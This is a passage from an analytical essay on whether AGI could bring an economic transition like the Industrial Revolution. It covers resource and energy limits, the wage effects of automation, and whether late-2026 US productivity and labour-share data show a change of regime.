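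The measure also leaves out some fixed inputs. It includes farmland but not the land under homes, offices and factories, and it puts no price on the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon dioxide. Estimates of long-run growth are very sensitive to such omissions. With productivity growth of 1 per cent, a τ of 0.03 implies growth of 33 per cent a year, while a τ of 0.1 implies 10 per cent.

A machine economy would also use resources in different proportions from today's. Binder notes that mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, so even a large rise in its costs would slow growth only slightly. Oil is the exception, since cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. If people also chose not to burn coal and gas, they would need solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants instead. Binder estimates that, at present costs, physical output would then take closer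 to two years than one to double.

### If nothing can replace the fixed factor

The outlook is much worse if resources and machines are gross complements. Output then approaches a ceiling however many machines people build, and the owners of the fixed factor eventually receive almost all income. If resources start with a share s of income, σ is the elasticity of substitution and technology does not improve, output can rise at most by a factor of

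(1/s)^(σ/(1−σ))

With a share of 5 per cent, this is about 3.6 if the elasticity is 0.3, 20 if it is 0.5, and 160,000 if it is 0.8. The growth test requires a factor of 6.7, so the economy would fail it with an elasticity of 0.3. It could pass with 0.5, but by the time it did, resource owners would receive a third of all income. A steep rise in their share would therefore be an early sign of such a limit. Trammell and Korinek think one is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future, partly because no rise is visible yet.

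The physicist Thomas Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), argues that growth must eventually end. World output has grown by about 3 per cent a year, while energy use has grown by about 2 per cent and output per unit of energy by about 1 per cent. Energy use cannot grow for ever on a finite planet, and efficiency has limits too. Electric motors already turn 80 to 90 per cent of their energy into motion, and the best lamps are within a factor of three of their theoretical maximum efficiency.

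After that, all growth would have to come from activities that need hardly any extra energy or materials, such as counselling or fine art. If half the economy depended on physical resources at the start and total output kept growing by 2.3 per cent a year, the physical part would shrink to 5 per cent of the economy after a century and 0.5 per cent after two. Food, energy and materials would become almost free. Murphy considers this absurd because one person could buy up the whole supply and raise the price.

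This argument rules out a resource share that shrinks towards zero, but not a constant one. With an elasticity of one, people would always spend 5 per cent of their income on resources, and resource prices would rise as output grew. Growth could then continue without anyone getting food or energy for almost nothing.

But a constant elasticity of one also implies that people can increase the value they get from the same energy and materials without limit. The past half-century is reasonable evidence that they could increase it while the economy grew severalfold. It is much weaker evidence for thousandfold growth, and Eden and Kuruc restrict their own conclusions to populations near or within historical experience.

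### How much energy is left

Energy is probably the most important physical limit, because people can use it to obtain other resources. Rare earth metals, for example, occur throughout the Earth's crust in low concentrations, so with enough energy people could keep extracting them.

Copper supply could limit the growth of solar power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that a hundredfold increase in energy use, supplied by solar plants of present design, would take about 20 billion tons of copper, while known and expected deposits hold about 6.6 billion. The Earth's crust contains thousands of times as much as the plants would need, but most of it is too thinly spread to mine at present costs. Building the plants would require better mining methods, designs that use less copper, or another metal in place of copper.

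Davidson and Hadshar point out that resource shortages have never capped GDP growth, because people used resources more efficiently, switched to substitutes or improved mining. They guess that this will continue, but call it an important question for further research. Past success is weaker evidence about an economy that doubles every year or two, since people would have far less time to find substitutes.

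Sunlight could support a lot more growth. People use energy at about 0.01 per cent of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the sunlight on less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts would be enough for a hundredfold increase in energy use. That figure includes all the light that falls on the area, so panels that convert a fifth of it into electricity would need five times the area.

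How long this room would last depends on the growth rate.

| Growth of energy use (% a year) | Years to a hundredfold increase | Years to a 10,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 203 | 405 |
| 10 | 48 | 97 |
| 20 | 25 | 51 |
| 100 | 7 | 13 |

If energy use rose 10,000-fold, it would about equal all the sunlight that reaches the planet. An economy growing at 20 per cent a year would reach that level in about 50 years if its energy use grew as fast as output. In the first two rows of the earlier table on growth paths, growth would not yet have reached 20 per cent by then. An economy confined to the Earth might therefore never reach the long-run rate the formula predicts, unless output grew much faster than energy use. But passing the growth test would take less than seven times today's energy use.

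Heat could become a problem sooner than supply, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. In Murphy's equation for the Earth's temperature, a hundredfold increase in energy use would warm the planet by about 1°C, and a thousandfold increase by about 9°C, not counting any effect of greenhouse gases. These estimates apply to nuclear power and fossil fuels. Solar panels add less heat, because the ground or sea beneath them would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway.

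*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) also treats energy supply and waste heat as the basic limits, and models how AI adds to energy demand. Because it takes the growth of demand as given, it can estimate how soon demand would reach a limit, but not how much rising energy prices would slow demand before then. In a speculative paper, *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, Naudé (2026) puts the limit about 26 years after the invention of artificial superintelligence.

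Solar farms in space could in principle supply over a billion times as much energy as people use now. They would not remove the limit for activities on Earth, because energy beamed down would still turn into heat.

### Inputs that take time to expand

A shortage of chips, electricity or data centres can hold back growth, but unlike with land, people can produce more of them given time. High prices alone are not enough to tell the two kinds of shortage apart. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first if AGI arrives, as investors compete for machinery and construction workers. Idle factories would then produce more, and more people might work in factories for a time.

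The important evidence is how quickly supply responds to demand. Computing power has responded quickly, doubling every ten months, but power stations and high-tech factories are slower to build. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts their construction time at one to three years, not counting permits, and cites Tesla's Shanghai factory, which took ten months, as the fastest case.

Electricity could limit growth in the early years. If every other product needed it in fixed proportion, output could grow no faster than utilities, which in Binder's transition model grow by 17 per cent a year during their first doubling and 35 per cent during their second. Both rates are above the 10 per cent threshold, whereas an input in fixed supply would allow no growth.

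Robots start from a much smaller base. The world makes perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year, and Binder expects production of robots of all kinds to reach tens of millions within a few years of AGI. Going from 10,000 to 10 million takes ten doublings, so reaching that in five years would mean doubling production every six months. Manufacturers could expand faster at first by converting car plants, which use similar parts, but the machine tools for making robots are scarce as well.

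These delays matter a great deal for forecasts of the next five or ten years, but much less for the comparison with the Industrial Revolution, which took a century. An input that people could expand but do not could still limit growth over that longer period. If permits or slow grid connections held growth in electricity supply to 3 per cent a year, and nothing could replace electricity, output could grow only slightly faster than 3 per cent, however many robots were available to build power stations.

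## What happens to wages when labour is no longer scarce

The two transitions differ most in what they do to wages. Industrialisation made labour scarce, and by Korinek's estimate it eventually raised pay to about 20 times what people need to survive. Machines that can do human work would end that scarcity. But British workers gained little during the first decades of industrialisation, and the reasons for that delay help show what could be different with AGI.

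### Engels' Pause

*Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) named the delay in wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. On Allen's figures, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital. New technology made workers more productive, which, like adding more workers, increased the need for machines, workshops and houses. Capital and labour were very poor substitutes, with an elasticity of about 0.2, so the shortage raised the return on capital from about 10 per cent a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent in the mid-nineteenth. Workers saved almost nothing, but capitalists reinvested part of their profits, and the capital stock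 eventually caught up. After that, wages rose along with output.

Bouscasse and colleagues put more weight on population, which grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. In their model, crowding on the land held wages down even as productivity rose, but this effect weakened as land became less important.

Population growth also matters in Allen's account, because every additional worker needed equipment and housing. When Allen simulated the same technical progress with a constant population, wages kept pace with output. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising, so population growth alone cannot explain the pause.

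Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, disputes that capital gained at the expense of workers. According to Crafts, Allen's own methods give a smaller gap, with output per worker up by 39 per cent and wages by 18 per cent. Crafts also distinguishes two measures of real wages. Money wages can be divided by the price of what workers buy, to measure how well they live, or by the price of what the economy produces, to measure how workers and owners share the output. The second measure grew faster in the early nineteenth century because exports such as cotton cloth were getting much cheaper.

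Using the second measure, Crafts finds that labour's share of income rose from 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860, whereas Allen finds that it fell to 44 per cent. Profits still grew from 17 per cent of income in 1770 to 31 per cent in 1860, but most of the gain came from landowners' share.

Crafts uses the correct measure of how income was divided, and his figures weaken the case that the workers' gains went to capital. They fit the population explanation better, since crowding would slow the growth of both wages and output per worker. He calculates that in earlier times, population growth as fast as Britain's up to 1820 would have cut wages by about 25 per cent, so even a small rise was a good result.

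Some workers did much worse than average. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) describes how power looms ruined Manchester's hand-loom weavers, many of whom worked 18-hour days for collapsing pay.

In both explanations, the pause ended because workers became scarce relative to capital or because land mattered less. If machines could do all human work, people could build more workers as well as more capital, so a pause in wage growth need not end the same way.

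### A smaller share can still mean higher pay

Whether wages fall along with labour's share depends on how fast output per worker grows. In the simplest model of full automation, each person adds a fixed amount to output, so the wage does not change and growth in output per worker exactly offsets the fall in labour's share. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants with the same mix of skills as the existing population. With constant returns to scale, wages return to their old level once investors have equipped the newcomers.

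If the immigrants have different skills, existing workers gain as a group, although those who compete most directly with the newcomers may lose. Similarly, wages rise if machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people. In the earlier economy, with one unit of labour and an elasticity of substitution of 2, a hundredfold increase in capital cuts labour's share from 50 to 9 per cent but raises the wage 5.5-fold. A ten-thousandfold increase cuts labour's share to 1 per cent and raises the wage about fiftyfold.

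### Cheap robots can leave people with less equipment

Wages can fall even with constant returns if capital moves away from human workers. Trammell and Korinek call technology with this effect "labor-depleting". In their earlier example, a worker has equipment worth $400,000 and earns $80,000 a year, and investors start building robots when a robot that replaces one worker costs $600,000. If robots get cheaper, investors build more of them. The robots use equipment too, so there is less for each worker, human or robot.

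| Cost of a robot that replaces one worker | Equipment per worker | Yearly wage |
|---|---|---|
| $600,000 | $400,000 | $80,000 |
| $100,000 | $67,000 | $39,000 |
| $30,000 | $20,000 | $24,000 |
| $10,000 | $6,700 | $15,600 |

The table assumes that only the price of robots changes. General productivity growth would push wages up again, but with robots at $10,000, productivity would have to rise about fivefold to bring the wage back to $80,000.

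Total income rises in this economy, but the gains go to the owners of capital, and workers who own none would be poorer. Someone who owned $400,000 of capital would earn $53,000 a year from it in the first row and about $620,000 in the last, before depreciation.

### Crowding without a floor

A fixed factor such as land can also lower wages, and the more important it is in production, the faster they fall. If machines are perfect substitutes for people and technology does not improve, a thousandfold increase in machines and other capital cuts wages by 29 per cent when land's output elasticity is 0.05. With an elasticity of 0.5, roughly the figure for England before industrialisation, the same increase cuts wages by 97 per cent.

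More machines can raise wages despite the crowding if they are imperfect substitutes for people. In Trammell and Korinek's model, this happens when the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is below 1/τ, where τ measures land's importance in production. That limit is 20 if τ is 0.05 but only 2 if τ is 0.5, so the decline in land's importance since 1760 also makes machines less likely to push wages down.

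If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, technical progress that makes both equally more productive does not raise wages in the long run, because the number of machines grows until crowding cancels the gain.

In the Malthusian regime, wages that fell below subsistence eventually recovered because the population shrank and labour became scarcer. Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that machines would prevent this recovery. People would keep adding machines as long as the machines covered their running costs, which could be less than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100, though people could still live well on other income.

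Barnett also thinks that faster innovation could keep wages rising for many years, until technology nears its physical limits. With τ at 0.05, the shortage of land would lower wages too slowly to make them collapse within 20 years. A collapse that soon would more likely come from the other shortage Barnett describes, in which AI workers multiply much faster than the railways, factories and other infrastructure they need.

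What a wage can buy also depends on relative prices. If housing, energy and food became relatively expensive, as Korinek thinks possible, wages could rise relative to the prices of everything the economy produces but fall relative to the prices of what workers buy. These two measures of wages also diverged during the Industrial Revolution.

### When computing power sets the wage

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) describes an economy in which wages stop growing but do not collapse. AI there can do any job if it has enough computing power, and the supply of computing power grows without limit. For physical jobs, computing power includes the energy and machinery that AI needs to act in the world.

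Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output cannot keep growing unless there is more of that work or its value rises without limit. Producing energy, delivering goods and doing science are likely examples. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of it. This might include hospitality, crafts, literature and the work of judges.

Suppose only people ran power stations. Output of everything else would grow with computing power, while electricity would not. The pay of power workers would rise until it was worth using AI instead. For this reason, machines eventually take on all bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it alongside them. If all work is of this kind, output becomes

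Y = q(C + H)

where C is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and q is the yearly output of one unit of computing power. (Restrepo writes Q for C and A for q.) As in Korinek's third formula, a plus sign joins people and machines.

A person earns the value of what the computing power needed to replace them could produce elsewhere. If it could produce goods worth $60,000 a year, the person earns $60,000 a year, even after the economy has grown a thousandfold. People in supplementary jobs that machines have not taken over earn less than their replacement would cost, because otherwise firms would automate those jobs.

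Labour's share of income is H/(C + H), which falls towards zero as computing power grows. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the chips of early 2026 could run 10 million AI workers if these were as efficient as the human brain. By a rough calculation, matching the world's 8 billion people would then take 800 times as much computing power, or about eight years of growth at the recent pace, and would reduce labour's share to a half. Some estimates of the brain's computing power are a thousand times higher, which would extend the time to about 16 years.

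Restrepo proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If they earned less, some of them could go back to producing without AI, and total output would rise. That cannot happen in an economy that already makes the best use of its resources.

The proof requires that labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs. In the robot example, people who left would still have to pay for land, and for equipment that could earn a much higher return among the robots. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if other resources are scarce, but expects AI to help expand the supply of some of them, including energy.

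Some workers could lose even if the proof holds. If computing power is the main constraint, machines take over tasks gradually and total wages rise. If better algorithms are the constraint, a breakthrough can automate the last task that requires a particular skill, and the pay of everyone with that skill drops at once. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, wages overall rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

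Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, but that after AGI "we would not be missed". Korinek describes workers in the Malthusian age in nearly the same way. In Restrepo's model, however, dispensable workers could still be well paid if replacing them took a lot of computing power.

### Comparative advantage and the horse

A common argument for high wages after AGI is that people would always have a comparative advantage in something. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, gives the example of an AI that can use a given amount of computing power to produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in an hour. The AI is five times as good at medicine, but its computing power is worth more in engineering, so the human keeps the medical job.

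The example shows that people would still have useful work, but not that the work would pay well. Suppose computing power becomes so plentiful that the same amount earns only $500 in engineering. Firms will move AI into medicine until it earns only $500 there too. An hour of the human doctor's work is then worth $100, half what it was before, even though the doctor still has a comparative advantage in medicine. Korinek similarly objects that people may benefit from trade with machines, but on steadily worsening terms.

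Smith replies that abundant AI would also make society richer, so demand for AI in its best uses would keep rising without limit, and so would the opportunity cost of diverting AI to human jobs. In Restrepo's model, the value of a unit of computing power instead settles at a constant, and so does the wage.

Critics often point to horses, whose numbers fell steeply after the invention of motor vehicles even though they still had a comparative advantage. Smith explains that horses needed urban land and the time of the people who looked after them, both of which had other uses. People could lose out similarly if AI competed with them for energy and land. Comparative advantage protects people better if the main limit on AI is something they do not need, such as computer chips. In a repost of the essay about two years later, Smith stressed that good jobs for everyone were possible but not guaranteed.

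Trammell and Korinek note that total inflation-adjusted spending on horses and sailboats has not approached zero, but *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people now keep far fewer horses than before the car, and largely for entertainment. Owners could stop breeding horses that cost more to keep than they earned. The number of people would not adjust in that way, so weaker demand for human work would mean lower pay or fewer jobs.

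### Work that people want a person to do

Some human work might survive because customers care who does it. Korinek lists eight reasons why demand for human work could continue after AGI. Four are mostly temporary: machines take time to build and spread, some skills are not written down, people may distrust machines, and the law reserves certain jobs for humans.

The other four could last longer. People may want carers and therapists who truly share their feelings, and they may prefer to watch human athletes and dancers. Many religions require a person to perform their rites. People may also have to judge whether AI systems act in line with human values. Korinek expects even this demand to weaken as AI improves, because anyone who insists on a human therapist would give up an AI therapist that keeps getting better.

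Restrepo argues that enough computing power could make up for the missing human touch. Few parents would refuse a far better AI doctor for a sick child just because it was not human. The argument is convincing for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but much weaker for a football match or a religious ceremony, where the human is part of what people pay for. Machines cannot supply that at any price, so Restrepo's limit on wages does not apply to such work.

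Wages would then depend on how much people spend on such work as they get richer. Suppose they always spend 5 per cent of total income on it, and workers earn nothing else. Labour's share of income would fall from 60 to 5 per cent, so output per worker would have to rise twelvefold before wages returned to their present level, which would take 26 years at 10 per cent growth. After that, wages would grow as fast as output. But if the share spent on this work halved every time output doubled, wages would never grow.

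Trammell and Korinek acknowledge that economic theory cannot predict what people in a much richer society will pay for work that they want a human to do. To keep labour's share above 30 per cent, the threshold for a new economic age, people would have to spend almost a third of all income on such work.

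## Whether current data show a change of regime

If machines were starting to replace labour across the economy, output per hour should be growing much faster and workers' share of income should be falling. Capital should keep earning a high return even as people build far more of it, and the industries that supply AI should depend less and less on human work. The table compares these predictions with American data for late 2026.

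| Indicator | Normal in the Industrial Age | Sign of a new regime | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | about 2% a year | about 10% a year for two decades | 2.4% over the past year |
| Labour share in business | 60–65% | about half the present figure | 52.7% |
| Return on capital | falls if capital outgrows effective labour | stays high however much capital grows | profits rising fast |
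| Human work needed to supply AI | large | small and falling | no good estimate |

### Output and productivity

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That is about 1.1 per cent over three months. The annual rate was 2.2 per cent in the second quarter, and *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) cites a running estimate of 2.9 per cent for the fourth. Quarterly rates often swing this much. A chart by Brown in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows that they ranged from 0.1 to 4 per cent during 2025.

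Growth over a full year is a better guide. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reported that output per hour was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier. The bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, raised the figure to 2.4 per cent. Since late 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3 per cent a year, which is faster than the 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019 but close to the average of 2.2 per cent since 1947.

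AI is probably not the main reason for the pickup in productivity. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that most of the pickup came before generative AI spread. They judge that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far, but they expect it to become large.

Even if AI has raised growth by as much as we should expect by now, the effect would be hard to detect. The AI use that Korinek and colleagues estimate for mid-2026 would raise GDP by about half a per cent, if use and output are related as in their modest 2030 scenario. That is about 0.15 percentage points a year over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release. The revision from 2.1 to 2.4 per cent was twice as large. Earlier in 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had also lowered its figures for hours worked in six consecutive quarters, which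 helped raise estimated productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent a year.

In the December release, productivity in nonfinancial corporations rose more sharply, by 5.0 per cent over the year. But statisticians estimate these companies' output from the incomes they generate, including profits, so errors in measuring profits or prices can look like changes in productivity. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the same period, and one year of fast growth in one part of the economy is weak evidence of a lasting acceleration.

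### How much growth comes from building data centres

The AI boom can raise GDP even if AI makes nobody more productive, because building data centres counts towards GDP. Furman (2026) estimated this effect in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, using the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend. About 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American GDP. In the simulation, the construction boom therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent.

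The accompanying rise in share prices made people wealthier and more willing to spend, bringing the total to about 0.6 per cent. This is the cumulative effect since mid-2024, so it added less than 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. Furman left productivity gains out of the simulation and described the signs of them as "debatable and not large".

The estimate comes from a single model and assumes that three-quarters of the extra investment is imported. The true share may be higher, which would make the effect smaller. If the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year.

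Even a historic investment boom need not end the Industrial Age. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that AI investment will average 3.6 per cent of GDP a year between 2025 and 2032. That is a larger share than the American canal, railway or electrification booms reached, and all of those took place within the Industrial Age.

The present boom is also much narrower than the expansion in models of full automation. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17 per cent of output and construction 20 per cent. In the United States, private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8 to 16.1 per cent of GDP since 2023–24. Spending on factory construction fell by 22 per cent over the past year. High interest rates may explain part of the decline, and much of the equipment for data centres comes from factories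 abroad. Still, American companies are not yet building the wide range of industries that machines would need to reproduce themselves.

### Labour's share and the return on capital

Workers' share of income has reached a record low on two official measures. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The full year is on track to be the first below 50 per cent since records began in 1929. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, which covers business outside farming and includes an estimate for the self-employed, was 52.7 per cent, the lowest since 1947. Both figures are below the 60 per cent that Korinek and colleagues use because the definitions differ. The threshold given earlier for a new age, half the present share,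 would be about 25 per cent on the first measure and 26 per cent on the second.

Most of the fall in the labour share happened before generative AI. The labour share in business stayed between 60 and 65 per cent from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' report on a speech by the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (*Fed's Barr*, 2026). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that it has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. The share has fallen by an average of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year since 2000. At that pace, it would take another 65 to 90 years to reach 26 per cent.

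The share fell faster during 2026, from 53.7 per cent in the first quarter to 52.7 per cent in the third. That is about half the average pace in the extreme 2030 scenario, where the share falls by roughly four points a year. But two quarters are too few to establish a trend, and later revisions could change the figures.

The decline could have causes other than automation. Workers may have lost bargaining power, or large companies may face less competition and charge higher prices. Barr warned that AI could strengthen such companies, but saw "relatively little displacement" of workers so far. Total hours worked in business rose slightly over the year, and hourly pay rose 0.7 per cent faster than consumer prices. Workers therefore got a smaller share of a larger total, as International Business Times also points out.

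Profits have grown much faster than pay. Nonfinancial corporations' profit per unit of output rose by 18.7 per cent over the year. This doesn't show that the return on capital rose, because that also depends on how much capital the companies used. A chip shortage can also make chipmakers very profitable even if no workers are replaced.

Even a genuine rise in the return on capital would not prove that a new regime had begun. According to Korinek and colleagues, an ordinary productivity boom also raises the return for some years, because companies need time to build more capital. As they do, the return falls back to normal and the gains go to wages. Allen estimates that the return on capital in Britain roughly doubled during Engels' pause, and wages caught up later. A return that stayed high after the capital stock had multiplied would distinguish full automation from such a boom, but this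 could take decades to observe.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a more systematic way to look for an approaching acceleration in growth. He started from the rapid fall in the price of computing. If the elasticity of substitution between computing and other inputs is above one, this fall leads companies to spend a growing share of their budgets on computers. Capital then grows faster than output, its share of income rises, and growth accelerates.

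Most of the tests showed no sign of an acceleration, and productivity growth was not speeding up. Capital's share of income was rising, and so was the share of information technology in the capital stock, but Nordhaus concluded that at those rates the economy was still about a century from the point where growth would take off.

The newer data give a similar picture on four of the tests.

| Test | Evidence in late 2026 | Passed? |
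|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth accelerates | 2.3% a year since 2019, close to the post-war average | No |
| Capital's share of income rises | Labour share at a record low | Yes, but slowly |
| Capital grows faster than output | Business investment at its highest share of GDP since 1982, but chips wear out or become obsolete quickly | Unclear |
| Information technology's share of capital rises | Data centres and their equipment take about 2.5% of GDP a year | Probably |

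The last result is weaker than it looks, because a rising share of spending on computing suggests easy substitution only if the price of computing is falling. But Carollo and colleagues report that demand from data centres has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs. A shortage of an input that is hard to replace also makes companies spend a larger share of their budgets on it. Much of the investment also reflects companies' forecasts of future demand.

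Nordhaus's tests work best if the economy approaches an acceleration gradually, and they could miss a sudden change. If AGI and capable robots raised the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour from 0.3 to above one within a few years, earlier trends might show no sign of it.

### Measuring the human work behind AI

A more direct test would measure how much human labour it takes to supply AI. The payrolls of AI companies cover only part of this labour, because these companies depend on chipmakers, construction firms, power stations and other suppliers.

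Suppose customers pay $100 for AI services, and the AI company spends $10 of it on wages. Another $3 pays staff at data centres, $2 pays workers who generate electricity, and $15 pays the people who make the chips and buildings that wear out. The rest goes to the owners of capital and natural resources. The labour share of the whole supply chain is then 30 per cent, three times the share that the AI company pays its own staff.

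This figure would help show how far the growth of AI could reduce the economy's dependence on labour. If labour's share of income in the rest of the economy stayed at 60 per cent, its national share would fall to 30 per cent only under the conditions in the table.

| Labour share of the AI supply chain | Share of the economy AI would need to take up |
|---|---|
| 10% | 60% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 30% | 100% |
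| 40% | impossible |

The measure would be useful because it requires no forecast of what AI will be able to do. Researchers could calculate it separately for each industry every year. If the labour share stayed high, an expanding AI industry would keep needing more engineers, electricians and builders, even if its products replaced workers elsewhere. A low and falling share would suggest that AI could expand with little additional human work.

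The calculation would be difficult because American data would miss a large part of the labour. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that information technology makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, and much of that equipment comes from abroad. High profits could also be misleading. If a chipmaker doubled its prices during a shortage, labour's share would fall even though each chip took as many hours to make as before. Researchers would therefore need to count hours of work as well as wages. The clearest sign of independence from labour would be that the AI supply chain's output multiplied while its total hours of work hardly grew.

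Even then, labour's share could rise again if a few human tasks in the chain turned out to be weak links.

### What an observer in 1800 could have seen

In 1800, a similar calculation for coal would have given evidence of a change of regime, because rent was only a small part of coal's price and coal already provided most of the energy used in England and Wales. But the national economy showed few signs of a revolution. Real wages had been stagnant for decades, and Malthus had published his theory in 1798, just as the economy it described was ending.

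Even in hindsight, historians found it hard to measure the acceleration. In the 1960s, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British income per person grew by about 1.6 per cent a year between 1801 and 1831. Work by Crafts and Harley in the 1980s led to much lower estimates, and Crafts's figure for the same period was about 0.5 per cent. Earlier estimates had given too much weight to cotton and iron, which grew rapidly but were a small part of the economy. As Bouscasse and colleagues point out, the revisions also imply that Britain was already richer in the mid-eighteenth century than historians had thought, so substantial growth must have begun earlier.

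Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that annual productivity growth rose by only about 0.3 percentage points in the early nineteenth century. No observer at the time could have detected such a small increase, especially since Britain held its first census only in 1801. The latest revision to American productivity growth was the same size.

Structural changes in the economy were easier to see, at least in principle. The population was growing quickly without the fall in wages that the Malthusian model predicted. By Tepper and Borowiecki's preferred estimates, landowners' share of income had dropped by almost a quarter since 1760. The American labour share has fallen by a somewhat smaller proportion since the beginning of this century.

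The comparison with 1800 shows that weak aggregate growth can accompany the early stages of a change of regime. But someone at the time could have attributed the same signs to better farming or more imported food, and earlier periods of prosperity, such as the Dutch golden age, had faded. The falling share of income going to land, the scarce factor, was a clue, but it became convincing only after decades of further decline.

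### Forecasts and the assumptions behind them

With data that fit so many futures, forecasts depend heavily on assumptions. Korinek and colleagues compare their scenarios with three groups of published estimates:

- The lowest, by the economist Daron Acemoglu and researchers at the OECD, imply a total gain of very roughly 1 or 2 per cent of GDP.
- Forecasts by banks and consultancies in 2023 were much higher. For example, economists at Goldman Sachs expected AI to add about 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth.
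- Models of AGI predict growth far above anything in the industrial record.

*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* reports that economists' growth forecasts are generally towards the lower end of the range and technologists' towards the higher end. Elon Musk's prediction of double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months is at the top. The public seems to be in between. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's abilities, use and effects on work. Using the median answers, their model projected that GDP in 2030 would be about 8 per cent higher than without AI.

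Much of the disagreement is about how many tasks AI will be able to do and how soon companies will adopt it. Forecasters who expect a small effect on growth typically assume that AI will affect a limited share of work and save a modest amount on each task. Those who expect a large effect assume that machines will eventually do nearly everything, including research and physical work, and that people will invest enough to build them in large numbers. The two groups can therefore agree about what AI does today and still make very different growth forecasts.

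Demand is another source of disagreement. Most growth models assume that people will buy or invest whatever the economy can produce. The essay on negative growth considers what could happen if income moved from workers, who spend most of it, to owners who already have nearly everything they want. In its example, workers spend 90 per cent of any extra income and owners spend 20 per cent. If labour's share of income fell from 60 to 5 per cent, output would drop by almost half, even though the economy could produce much more.

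That example assumes that none of the owners' savings are invested. Investment would normally make up for much of the lost spending. In a second version with investment, output still falls if interest rates cannot drop far enough for companies to invest the extra savings. The essay concludes that growth would probably not turn negative, since people keep finding new things to want and governments could redistribute income. But weak demand could keep growth towards the lower end of current forecasts.

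The dispute over adoption may be the first that data can help settle. The extreme scenario requires the share of human work done with AI to double every nine or ten months until 2030. Surveys of AI use could show within a year or two whether the share is growing that fast, well before the effect on GDP is clear.
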